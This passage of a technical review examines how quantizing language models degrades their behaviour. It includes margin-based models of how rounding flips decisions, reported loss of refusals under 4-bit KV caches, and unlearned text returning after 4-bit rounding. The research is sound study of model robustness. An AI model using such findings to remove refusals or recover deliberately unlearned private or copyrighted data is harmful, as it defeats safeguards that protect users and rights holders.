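Chang and colleagues explain the result by a reversal during normalization, in which longer residual vectors become shorter than the others. Much of a long vector's length comes from outlier channels, and the scaling weight γ is often smallest for the largest outliers. For example, the vector (10, 1, 1, 1) is 3.8 times as long as (2, 1, 1, 1) before normalization. If γ is (0.1, 1, 1, 1), normalization turns them into about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76), and the second is now 3.3 times as long as the first. The same weight errors then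 affect the second vector more.

In most upper layers, the length of the normalized vector and the error in the feed-forward output had a correlation above 0.6. But no experiment changed the vectors' lengths to test whether the errors would change too, so the correlation doesn't establish that length affects the error.

### Where the damage enters

To see where predictions go wrong, Chang and colleagues converted each layer's residual vector directly into token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. In the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, predictions for the vulnerable documents stayed poor until about layer 36 and then improved sharply. These documents depend on corrections in the late layers, which need accurate input.

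Keeping the last seven layers at 16 bits reduced perplexity on the vulnerable documents only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 in the original model. Most of the damage had apparently accumulated in the activations before those layers.

The researchers then used activation patching on the upper half of the layers, copying selected activations from the original model into the quantized one while both processed the same text. In the feed-forward part, one matrix computes a gate for each hidden channel, a second computes the values that the gate multiplies, and a third writes the result to the residual stream. The table gives perplexity on the vulnerable documents with 3-bit AWQ.

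| Activations restored | Llama3-8B | Mistral-12B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.68 | 8.67 | 5.25 |
| Attention outputs | 9.27 | 7.61 | 4.73 |
| Values that the gate multiplies | 9.97 | 12.49 | 3.24 |
| Gate outputs | 6.42 | 6.13 | 2.94 |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 5.95 | 6.05 | 2.73 |
| Original model | 5.62 | 5.60 | 2.66 |

Restoring the gate outputs removed most of the damage. Errors in the gates' inputs did more harm than errors in the gates' own weights. In Llama3-8B with 3-bit NormalFloat, restoring the inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53. Restoring the weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45, because a gate with accurate weights still makes mistakes if its input is wrong.

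### Unusual texts often suffered less

Chang and colleagues also tested whether unusual documents, meaning those to which the original Llama3-70B assigned a low probability, had larger errors. They had smaller ones. With 3-bit AWQ, the average error was 0.14 for the most unusual documents and 0.67 for the most predictable. With GPTQ, the figures were 0.30 and 1.00. The documents with large errors covered all 24 topics in a standard classification, and no topic made up more than 12% of them.

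On questions about named entities, the 3-bit Mistral model's accuracy fell by more than 10% for moderately popular entities. It fell less for the most and least popular ones.

This pattern may arise partly because models already get many obscure questions wrong before rounding, so they have fewer correct answers to lose. The results therefore do not show that rare knowledge is robust to rounding once a model has it, but they are evidence against a general rule that rounding harms unusual inputs most.

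### Weakened signals and broken computation

Accumulated noise reasonably describes the damage at 4 bits, but Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that ordinary 2-bit rounding causes a different kind of failure. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on simple facts, such as the capital of a country. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ, on facts that the original model got right and the 4-bit version got wrong.

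| Measure | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | Usually in the top few | In the thousands |
| Effect of restoring early activations at the subject's last token | Often recovers the answer | Almost none |
| Gate inputs with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
| Similarity of feed-forward outputs to the original (1 = same direction) | About 0.8 | Near 0 |

In the 4-bit build, the correct answer still gains probability in the middle and late layers, but not enough to become the top prediction. Zhou and colleagues call this signal degradation. In the 2-bit build, the correct answer never emerges, which they call computation collapse. On facts that the 4-bit build still answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% with only the first layer at 2 bits, and to 2.5% with the first six layers at 2 bits.

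Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits recovered 68% of the facts lost at 4 bits, and amplifying the output of the model's most confident layer raised this to 75%. These percentages probably overstate the benefit, because the test contained only facts that one particular build had got wrong, and any change in the rounding would recover some answers that had lost by a narrow margin.

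The number of bits does not by itself determine whether rounding weakens a signal or stops a computation from working. Choi and colleagues rounded mixture-of-experts models to about 2 bits per expert weight, and the models still solved most of their programming problems. The distinction matters because a model of small random errors can describe only the first kind of failure.

### The margin model

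Xu and colleagues derive the chance of a flip from a simple model of refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its activation vector h, measured along a direction w, exceeds a threshold θ. The margin is

$$m=w^\top h-\theta$$

Rounding adds noise ε to h, so the margin becomes m + wᵀε. If the noise in each channel is independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the noise on the margin is normal with standard deviation σ = s‖w‖. A refusal flips when this noise is below −m, which has the probability

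$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula also applies to a choice between two tokens, with m as the gap between their scores.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves, without any assumption about the noise, that the top option stays on top if every score moves by less than half the margin between the top two. In the worst case, the top score falls and the runner-up's rises, but together they move by less than the full margin, so their order doesn't change.

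The expected flip rate for a set of prompts is the average of Φ(−m/σ) over their margins. Suppose a model refuses every prompt in a set, 90% of them with a margin of 4 and the other 10% with a margin of 0.5.

| Noise σ | Flips at margin 4 | Flips at margin 0.5 | Overall flip rate | Share of flips from narrow margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 0% | 15.9% | 1.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 30.9% | 3.1% | 99.9% |
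| 2 | 2.3% | 40.1% | 6.1% | 66% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 45.0% | 18.8% | 24% |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, so each row has about one bit less than the row above. Nearly all the flips come from the narrow group at first, but the overall rate rises faster once the wide group begins to flip too. Losing a single bit can therefore have a large effect if most of a model's refusals have similar margins.

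The average margin is a poor guide to the flip rate. In this example it is 3.65, and at σ = 1 a prompt with that margin would flip only 0.013% of the time, but the actual flip rate is more than 200 times higher.

Under this noise model, zero-mean noise flips a choice between two options at most half the time, however strong the noise. Yet Xu and colleagues found that a 4-bit KV cache flipped 90.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals on one benchmark. Zero-mean noise on a fixed refusal margin cannot explain that figure, so a systematic shift or a breakdown of the computation must have contributed.

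### Noise in a weak direction

The margin model takes σ as given. A second result from Xu and colleagues concerns how noise of equal strength in every direction affects a weak signal. If h has d channels and the noise in each has variance s², the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}}=\frac{\|h\|^2}{d\,s^2}$$

Now take a subspace S with r dimensions, and let h_S be the part of h that lies in it. The noise in the subspace has a total variance of rs², so

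$$\mathrm{SNR}_S=\frac{\|h_S\|^2}{r\,s^2}=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|h_S\|^2/r}{\|h\|^2/d}$$

The factor α is the signal's energy per dimension in the subspace, relative to the average over all dimensions. If the ratio is 100 for the whole vector and α is 0.01, the ratio in the subspace is 1, so the signal is no stronger than the noise. For a single direction with its threshold at zero, the margin model gives a flip probability of Φ(−1), or 16%. With α = 1, the margin would be ten times the noise, and a flip would be practically impossible.

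A behaviour that depends on a small number of directions is not necessarily fragile, because one direction can carry more than its share of energy, which puts α above 1. Xu and colleagues note that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain why refusal can fail long before perplexity rises. But they infer this range from the gap it is meant to explain, so it is not independent evidence that refusal is a weak signal.

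Two further steps in the argument are uncertain. If a direction has a large value for harmful and harmless prompts alike, its energy is high, but the margin (the difference that decides a refusal) may still be small.

The noise also seems to favour directions that the model uses heavily, even at 4 bits. Zhou and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of the rounding error with those of the original activations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. They describe the 4-bit error as resembling random noise. But if Zhou and colleagues used the same overlap formula as for the activations, two random sets of 50 directions among 4,096 channels would score only about 0.012.

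### Reward models and judges

Reward models, which score replies during preference training, allow a direct test of the margin model because the margin of each comparison can be measured. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. They set σ to the standard deviation of the change in the margin rather than fitting it to the flips. The table shows five of their 30 combinations of model and method.

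| Reward model and method | Decisions with margins below 2σ | Flips that were among them | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, NormalFloat | 24.9% | 97.7% | 3.80% | 5.23% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain rounding | 37.1% | 94.2% | 7.36% | 8.23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NormalFloat | 17.9% | 98.2% | 2.45% | 3.65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 26.0% | 88.9% | 5.17% | 5.66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NormalFloat | 11.4% | 100% | 1.46% | 2.35% |

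In all 30 combinations, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ. Some concentration at small margins is inevitable, because a wider margin flips only if the noise is unusually large. The model's predicted flip rate was too high in every combination, and Shewale and colleagues do not establish why. Larger reward models were more stable mainly because fewer of their decisions were close. In Qwen3-8B with NormalFloat, only 7% of the margins were below 2σ.

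The formula failed for some language models that judge replies by answering "A" or "B". For Qwen2.5-3B with plain rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of the flipped decisions had margins of three to five times σ, where normal noise would cause almost no flips.

Margins are better at identifying fragile decisions than at predicting how many will change. In pairs of reply comparisons where one flipped and the other did not, the flipped one had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time. But measuring the flip rate on 200 problems predicted the overall rate on similar data with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the margin-based formula.

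In another test, *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two language models that fill in several tokens at once. When the margin was below 0.1, rounding changed 47% of the tokens in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected from zero-mean noise. Across all margins, a normal curve matched the flip rates with average errors of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points, but this study did fit σ to the flips.

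### Margins that shrink or shift

If rounding moves margins systematically, a more general formula is

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{cm+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

A value of c below 1 shrinks every margin, and a negative b lowers every margin by the same amount. Shrinking the margins doesn't flip any decisions by itself, but it makes noise more likely to flip them. In the example with margins of 4 and 0.5, halving the margins at σ = 1 has the same effect as doubling σ, so the flip rate rises from 3.1% to 6.1%. With b = −1 instead, the flip rate is 7.0%, and most of the narrow refusals flip.

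The evidence is mixed on which of these happens. *HiFA4* (2026) found narrower margins with 4-bit attention, even on questions the model still answered correctly. In the smallest reward model, plain rounding shrank margins by about 41%. But adding shrinkage and a constant shift to the formula improved Shewale and colleagues' predictions on new data in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Their model has 421 million parameters and chooses among named options. They found almost no shrinkage, with the scaling factor c between 0.95 and 1.01, but the shift b moved from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. Part of this shift may come from how they measured it. When an option has several rivals, noise raises the scores of some of them, which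 narrows the gap to the best rival even if the noise on each score averages zero.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found no general downward shift for next tokens. The study covered 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Among close decisions, a median of 50.4% of the margins moved down. The flip rate was therefore roughly

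$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\overline{|\Delta m|}$$

where ρ(0) is the density of margins near zero and the last factor is the average size of the shift. An extra bit should then roughly halve the number of flips.

### Familiarity and uncertain answers

Decisions on a rare type of input can be fragile because the model is less sure about them. For Khan and Tiwari's model, only 4% of margins were below 1 on the kinds of task it had seen in training, compared with 59% on public benchmarks in an unfamiliar format. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of the decisions on the familiar tasks and 21.4% on the unfamiliar ones. This may not apply to refusals, which can be rare in use and still have wide margins.

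Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, measured how strongly uncertainty predicts whether quantization will change a model's answers about social groups. Across several datasets, 10% to 20% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with less than 2% of the most confident ones in most datasets. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantization, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes. Unlike with the reward models, larger models were not consistently more stable.

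Where the average stayed stable, the highest flip rate was 21%, in open-ended conversations whose replies another model classified. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13% to 14% of the answers flipped. Even with stable averages, bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others.

Refusal rates are less likely to stay flat. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers 50, and rounding flips 4% of each group. The model loses 38 refusals and gains 2, so its refusal rate falls by 3.6 percentage points, even though each kind of decision was equally likely to flip. Whether the rate rises or falls depends partly on how many refusals and answers there were to flip.

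When rounding error changes a model's decision, the model usually switches to the option that was already in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that in models that use software tools, quantization mostly increased mistakes the original model already made, and only 0.18% of failures were of a new kind. By the same reasoning, a refusal is most likely to change when a compliant answer was already a close second.

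### How one token redirects a reply

Once a quantized model outputs a different token from the full-precision model, the two are continuing different texts. The full-precision model might also reply differently if it continued from the quantized model's text, so later differences between their outputs no longer measure rounding error alone.

Felicio avoids this complication by giving both models the same text and comparing their choices at each position. If 1% of those choices differ and the differences are independent, the chance that a 200-token reply contains no change is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most replies that long would diverge somewhere.

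Many of these changes do not matter. For example, two synonyms may have nearly equal scores, and either can lead to the same answer. In a related test by Shewale and colleagues, a reward model and its quantized copy each chose the best of 64 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. They picked different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%.

The opening of a reply to a harmful request is different because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. In the earlier example, the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.6 and the first word of a compliant reply has 0.4, so the margin between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With σ = 0.4, greedy decoding would switch to the compliant opening about 16% of the time. The rest of the reply may then comply too, even if every later choice has a wide margin.

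If the software samples tokens at random instead, there is no sharp threshold. Lowering the refusal's margin by 0.4 reduces the probability of refusal from 60% to about 50%. The original model would already have complied in some samples, so testers need several replies to each prompt to detect the change.

When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model's choice between them can change even without quantization. Scores in bf16 are coarsely spaced, and Felicio found exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studied tokens that changed when the server processed a prompt in a different batch. The median gap between the two leading scores was 0.125. Training the model to widen this gap reduced these changes from 197 to 128, but accuracy fell.

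In 2025, a precision fault in token selection affected users of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) confirms that the company investigated complaints about degraded replies that September and found several causes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces one of them to a mismatch between number formats. The models computed token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

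According to InfoQ (2025), the compiler fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic rolled back the change and replaced an approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one. The fault did not come from rounding the weights or the cache. It also overlapped with two other faults, so the damage it did on its own cannot be measured from the complaints.

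## Whether small weight changes and weak features are lost first

The common explanation for lost refusals is that rounding destroys weak or rarely used pathways first. If that is right, the same pattern should appear elsewhere. Researchers have looked for it in weights that training barely changed, in weak internal features, and in knowledge of rare words and obscure facts.

### Training changes smaller than a step

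In the earlier example, a grid with a step of 0.05 rounds a weight of 0.137 to 0.15. If further training lowers the weight to 0.136, it still rounds to 0.15, so the change disappears from the quantized model. The stored value doesn't change until the weight falls below 0.125.

Some weights start close to such a boundary. A weight that training lowers from 0.1255 to 0.1245 rounds to 0.15 before the change and 0.10 after it, so rounding makes the change fifty times larger. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, the share whose stored value changes is the size of the change divided by the step, here 0.001/0.05, or 2%. When training lowers 1,000 such weights by 0.001 each, about 20 stored values fall by a whole step and the rest stay the same. The sum of the weights falls by about 1 with or without rounding, although rounding adds a random variation of about 0.2.

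A training change can survive in the weights' combined effect even if most weights round back to their old values. It is lost completely when the rounding step is so wide that nearly all the weights round to the same number.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns

The best evidence on small weight changes comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate for unlearning, which scales each update, is typically 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B.

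Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives rounding. They made models unlearn a set of BBC news articles in two ways. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text like the rejected reply in DPO. They combined each method with a restraint, either ordinary training on articles the model should keep (GDR) or a penalty for changing its token probabilities on those articles (KLR). The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

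| Model | Forgotten articles, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Kept articles, 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Trained without the forgotten articles | 33.1 | not reported | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, GDR | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, KLR | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, GDR | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
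| NPO, KLR | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

The unlearned models did not regain the forgotten knowledge at 8 bits, but at 4 bits every one of them scored close to the quantized original. The model that had never seen the articles gained little at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave results within three points of plain rounding. Across the news articles and a second test on the Harry Potter books, models unlearned with a constraint meant to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83% after it.

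*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures for the news articles, about 13% before rounding and 54% after. But its scores for these models are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. The percentages match the models' scores for copying the articles word for word, divided by the original model's 16-bit score of 58.4. Rounding the original model to 4 bits lowers its copying score to 34.2, and the unlearned models reach about 92% of that score after rounding.

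*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new training runs of Llama-2-7B on the same two sets of texts, and got a different result. When all the weights were updated, 4-bit rounding never raised a model's copying score by more than 0.4 points. Some of these models had barely unlearned anything, so they had little to recover. But gradient ascent with either restraint had cut the copying of Harry Potter to zero, and it stayed at zero after rounding. In the corresponding runs by Zhang and colleagues, copying had returned to 17.9 and 75.6. Whether unlearned text returns therefore seems to depend on details of the training, perhaps including the strength of the restraint.

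### Lost updates or a sharp minimum

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to updates that are smaller than the 4-bit step. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured these updates in a Llama-2-7B model unlearned by gradient ascent with GDR. The weights changed by only 0.00003 on average, and 83% of them did not change at all, even at 16 bits. With one scale per tensor, 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

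At 8 bits, 99.0% of the weights were still unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting by the same method survived 8-bit rounding. The scales in the two studies may have differed, but changes in about 1% of the weights could be enough to preserve the effect. Practical 4-bit builds, which use a separate scale for each small group of weights, also preserve more of the changes. A large share of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence that the training has lost its effect.

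Wang and colleagues propose a different cause. They argue that unlearning stops in a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weight values outside which the model no longer forgets. If rounding adds an error e to the weights W, the training loss L changes approximately to

$$L(W+e)\approx L(W)+g^{\top}e+\tfrac12\,e^{\top}C\,e$$

where g is the slope of the loss and C its matrix of second derivatives, which is large in a sharp minimum. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over one step Δ, the slope term averages zero and the expected increase is

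$$\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\,\mathrm{tr}(C)$$

A symmetric 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as the 8-bit step, so the expected damage is about 330 times greater. This explanation therefore also predicts that forgetting can survive rounding to 8 bits but fail at 4 bits.

To support this explanation, Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around one unlearned model along two random directions. The loss for forgetting changed much more steeply than the loss for the knowledge to be kept. But unlearning had also damaged the models' knowledge of the articles they were supposed to keep, and 4-bit rounding restored it almost exactly to the quantized original's level (last two columns of the table). A sharp minimum does not easily explain this, because random errors would be unlikely to repair damage so consistently. Weights that round back to their original values would repair it. Sharpness may still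 help to explain why such a small error undoes the forgetting.

### Larger and low-rank updates

If weight updates are too small to survive rounding, larger ones should last. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002, but updated only the parts of the model that most affected the unwanted text. For NPO with GDR, this cut the score for copying Harry Potter at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0. The score for answering questions about the books fell less, from 31.9 to 24.4, and the score for knowledge of the texts the model was meant to retain fell from 53.2 to 43.2. In another run, the method reduced accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 35.1% to 0.2%, even before rounding.

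Wang and colleagues instead rounded the most sensitive rows of weights during unlearning and updated only selected layers. For gradient ascent with KLR on the news articles, this lowered the score for unwanted knowledge at 4 bits from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 34.6 they report for the method of Zhang and colleagues. It also kept more of the other knowledge, 38.9 compared with 32.5. This does not settle which explanation is right, because training with rounded weights favours both flatter minima and changes large enough to survive rounding.

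Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) concentrates the update. The original matrix stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Abitante and colleagues used this method with learning rates of at least 0.0001 and merged the update into the weights before rounding. At 4 bits, it reduced the score for answers about Harry Potter from 23.6 to 0 for gradient ascent with KLR and preserved more of the other knowledge. But on the news articles, it raised the copying score for NPO with GDR from 23.9 to 37.8. Their ordinary updates had not failed after rounding, so these results show a different balance between forgetting and keeping knowledge more than a way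 to stop forgotten knowledge from returning.

Pushing the model's outputs further from the original's during unlearning helped even less. Mishra and Mehreen's 4-bit models had copying scores between 24.2 and 37.0 with this method and 24.4 without it.

### Whether refusal training makes similarly small changes

None of these unlearning studies measured how far refusal training moves the weights, so any parallel with refusal is an inference. There is reason to expect a parallel, because NPO is adapted from DPO, which developers use to train refusals, and preference training usually restrains how far the model drifts from its starting point.

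The training that follows pretraining teaches a model to answer questions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse. 4-bit builds can usually still answer questions and converse, so rounding doesn't usually erase all of this training, which would leave a raw text predictor. Refusal could still be more vulnerable than the rest if developers add it last and with smaller updates.

Xu and colleagues found that rounding the KV cache reduces refusals. Lost weight changes also cannot explain this result, because rounding the cache does not change the weights.

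A developer with copies of a model from before and after safety training could round both to 4 bits to test whether rounding erases the small weight changes from that training. If the two rounded copies answer both harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, rounding has undone the safety training. If the safety-trained copy loses refusals but otherwise still differs from the earlier one, the lost refusals probably have another cause.

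### Features inside the model

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to test whether weak signals fail first. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many respond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a type of phrase.

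Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with one scale per output channel, ran the original and rounded models on the same text, and applied the same SAE to the activations of both. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5. If rounding only added independent noise to a feature, the noise variance would be 23% of the feature's own variance at a correlation of 0.9 and 300% at 0.5.

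| Bits | Surviving, Pythia | Damaged, Pythia | Surviving, Gemma | Damaged, Gemma | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly all the features that did not survive were blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Rounding destroyed many features only at 4 or 5 bits. These rates probably overstate the harm in common 4-bit builds, which use finer groups and better rounding methods.

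A feature's highest activation in the original model was the best single predictor of survival. At 6 bits, only 5% of Gemma's features in the lowest quarter by this measure survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. The figures for Pythia were 13% and 96%. This supports the idea that weak features are lost first, but part of the result follows from using correlation to measure survival, because the same amount of noise lowers a weak feature's correlation more than a strong one's.

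Features that were active on more tokens were more likely to fail. When Duan controlled for activation strength, rarer features survived at least as well as common ones. Removing the smallest 16–18% of the weights damaged largely the same features as rounding to 6 bits, so whether a feature is damaged seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method.

However, this comparison excluded the rarest features. Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, or about 500 of the 500,000 tokens used for Gemma. That left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features. A feature that responds only to an unusual kind of harmful request could easily be among those excluded.

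The perplexity results also need some caution. Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits even though 19% of its features did not survive. In a second test with longer passages, it also improved at 6 bits, from 46.4 to 44.8. A perplexity of 46 is surprisingly poor for this model, since Singh and colleagues measured 15.3 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same collection of text. Different tokens and passage lengths make the numbers hard to compare, but the gap suggests a problem with the Gemma setup. The changes in features are measurable, but the experiment did not test whether they alter any behaviour.

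### An early result from image classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) popularised the idea that compression disproportionately harms rare cases. They trained 30 image classifiers for each setting and looked for classes whose accuracy changed by more or less than the overall average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%. Accuracy on 637 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average.

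Rounding had a much weaker effect. With 8-bit integers throughout, overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points and 119 classes stood out. With 16-bit floating point, 58 did. About 50 classes would stand out by chance at the significance level used.

Hooker and colleagues also identified images for which the compressed models' most common answer differed from the original models'. The original models classified 40% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When people examined a sample, 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required a choice between closely related classes, compared with 9%. Many of the affected images were therefore ambiguous, which is at least as consistent with narrow margins as with rarity, although Hooker and colleagues describe these images as a "long tail" of less frequent examples.

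### Rare words

Singh and colleagues provide stronger evidence that exposure during training matters. They tested 27 models, stored as 216 files at different precisions, by prompting them to define each of the 429 uncommon words and to write sentences containing it. Rounding Granite-4.0-H-1B to about 2.6 bits cut its correct definitions from 84% to 48%, but the share of its sentences that included the requested word fell only from 91% to 89%. For example, it no longer identified "dirge" as an English word, yet it wrote a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

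Comparing rare words with 100 common ones is more informative about rarity than comparing definition with repetition, because the task stays the same. Defining a word is harder than repeating one from the prompt, so the gap between those two tasks could reflect difficulty rather than rarity. The 1-billion-parameter Granite model lost 44% of its correct definitions for rare words and 12% for common ones. LFM2-700M lost 42% for rare words and none for common ones. Among the rare words, losses were also greatest for the rarest. Of the words that Qwen2.5-1.5B had defined correctly, rounding removed 80% in the rarest third and 53% in the least rare third. This trend was significant in six of the seven models below 2 billion parameters that had a build at this precision.

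A larger total number of stored weights seems to offer some protection. LFM2-8B-A1B uses about 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters for each token, but it lost only 9% of its definitions. The loss also varies between builds of the same model. Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% in the build from Ollama and 44% in one from Unsloth.

Singh and colleagues measured perplexity for only one of the three completely unusable models, and its score was enormous. Outside those three, perplexity was a poor guide to how many definitions a model lost. It rose by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in the Granite model, but Qwen lost only 4% of its definitions.

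The rare words may have failed because the model stores their meanings less robustly, or because it chooses the words of their definitions by narrower probability margins. Singh and colleagues did not record token probabilities, so they could not separate the two explanations.

### Popular and obscure entities

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for facts in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, with popular entities losing more than obscure ones. They compressed their three models by rounding or removing weights, then measured the share of its original accuracy that each popularity group kept. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, popular entities kept a smaller share in almost every case, although they remained the most accurate group.

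With three standard 4-bit rounding methods, the share retained for every group stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. Removing weights caused larger differences, and in one family of weight-removal methods the share retained for obscure entities was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure.

The ratio can also make obscure knowledge look more durable than it is. Suppose a model correctly answers 450 of 1,000 popular questions and 150 of 1,000 obscure ones. Compression then makes 20% of the correct answers in each group wrong and 2% of the wrong answers right. The popular group ends with 371 correct answers, or 82% of its original score, and the obscure group with 137, or 91%. Both groups lost knowledge at the same rate, but the obscure group had more wrong answers that could become right.

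Such changes in both directions probably occurred here, because even mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong while overall accuracy changed little. But Wu and colleagues also counted lost answers separately, which avoids the problem with the ratio, and obscure entities still had the smallest losses on PopQA. When 5% of the layers were removed, for example, the loss was 19% for obscure entities and 38% to 40% for the others. The order was less consistent on a second set of questions.

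### Which kinds of rarity matter

Infrequent use is the least supported explanation for damage. Duan found more damage in features that were active more often, and Chang and colleagues found smaller errors on unusual web documents. Experts that the router rarely selects may be an exception, because the quantizer may have too little data to round them well.

Limited exposure during training predicts which word meanings small models lose at very low precision, but not which facts larger models lose. It should matter little to someone running an ordinary 4-bit build of a model with several billion parameters. Weak activation is a better predictor of which features are damaged inside the network, but nobody has yet linked that damage to a lost behaviour.

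The unlearning results concern how little training changed the weights, which is separate from how often a behaviour is used. A behaviour that depends on tiny changes could disappear when the weights are rounded to 4 bits, even if the model uses it in every conversation.

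## Refusal when the KV cache is quantized

Rounding the KV cache leaves the weights unchanged, so any loss of refusals must come from rounding the keys and values that the model computes as it runs. Xu and colleagues argue that a few outlier channels with large values force a coarse rounding step, which ruins the channels that carry refusal. Their study is the most direct test of that explanation.

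### Models, prompts and scoring

The researchers tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. These included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, another 320 from HarmBench, and 450 prompts from XSTest, some unsafe and some that only look unsafe. Another 541 came from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, and the researchers wrote the remaining 63.

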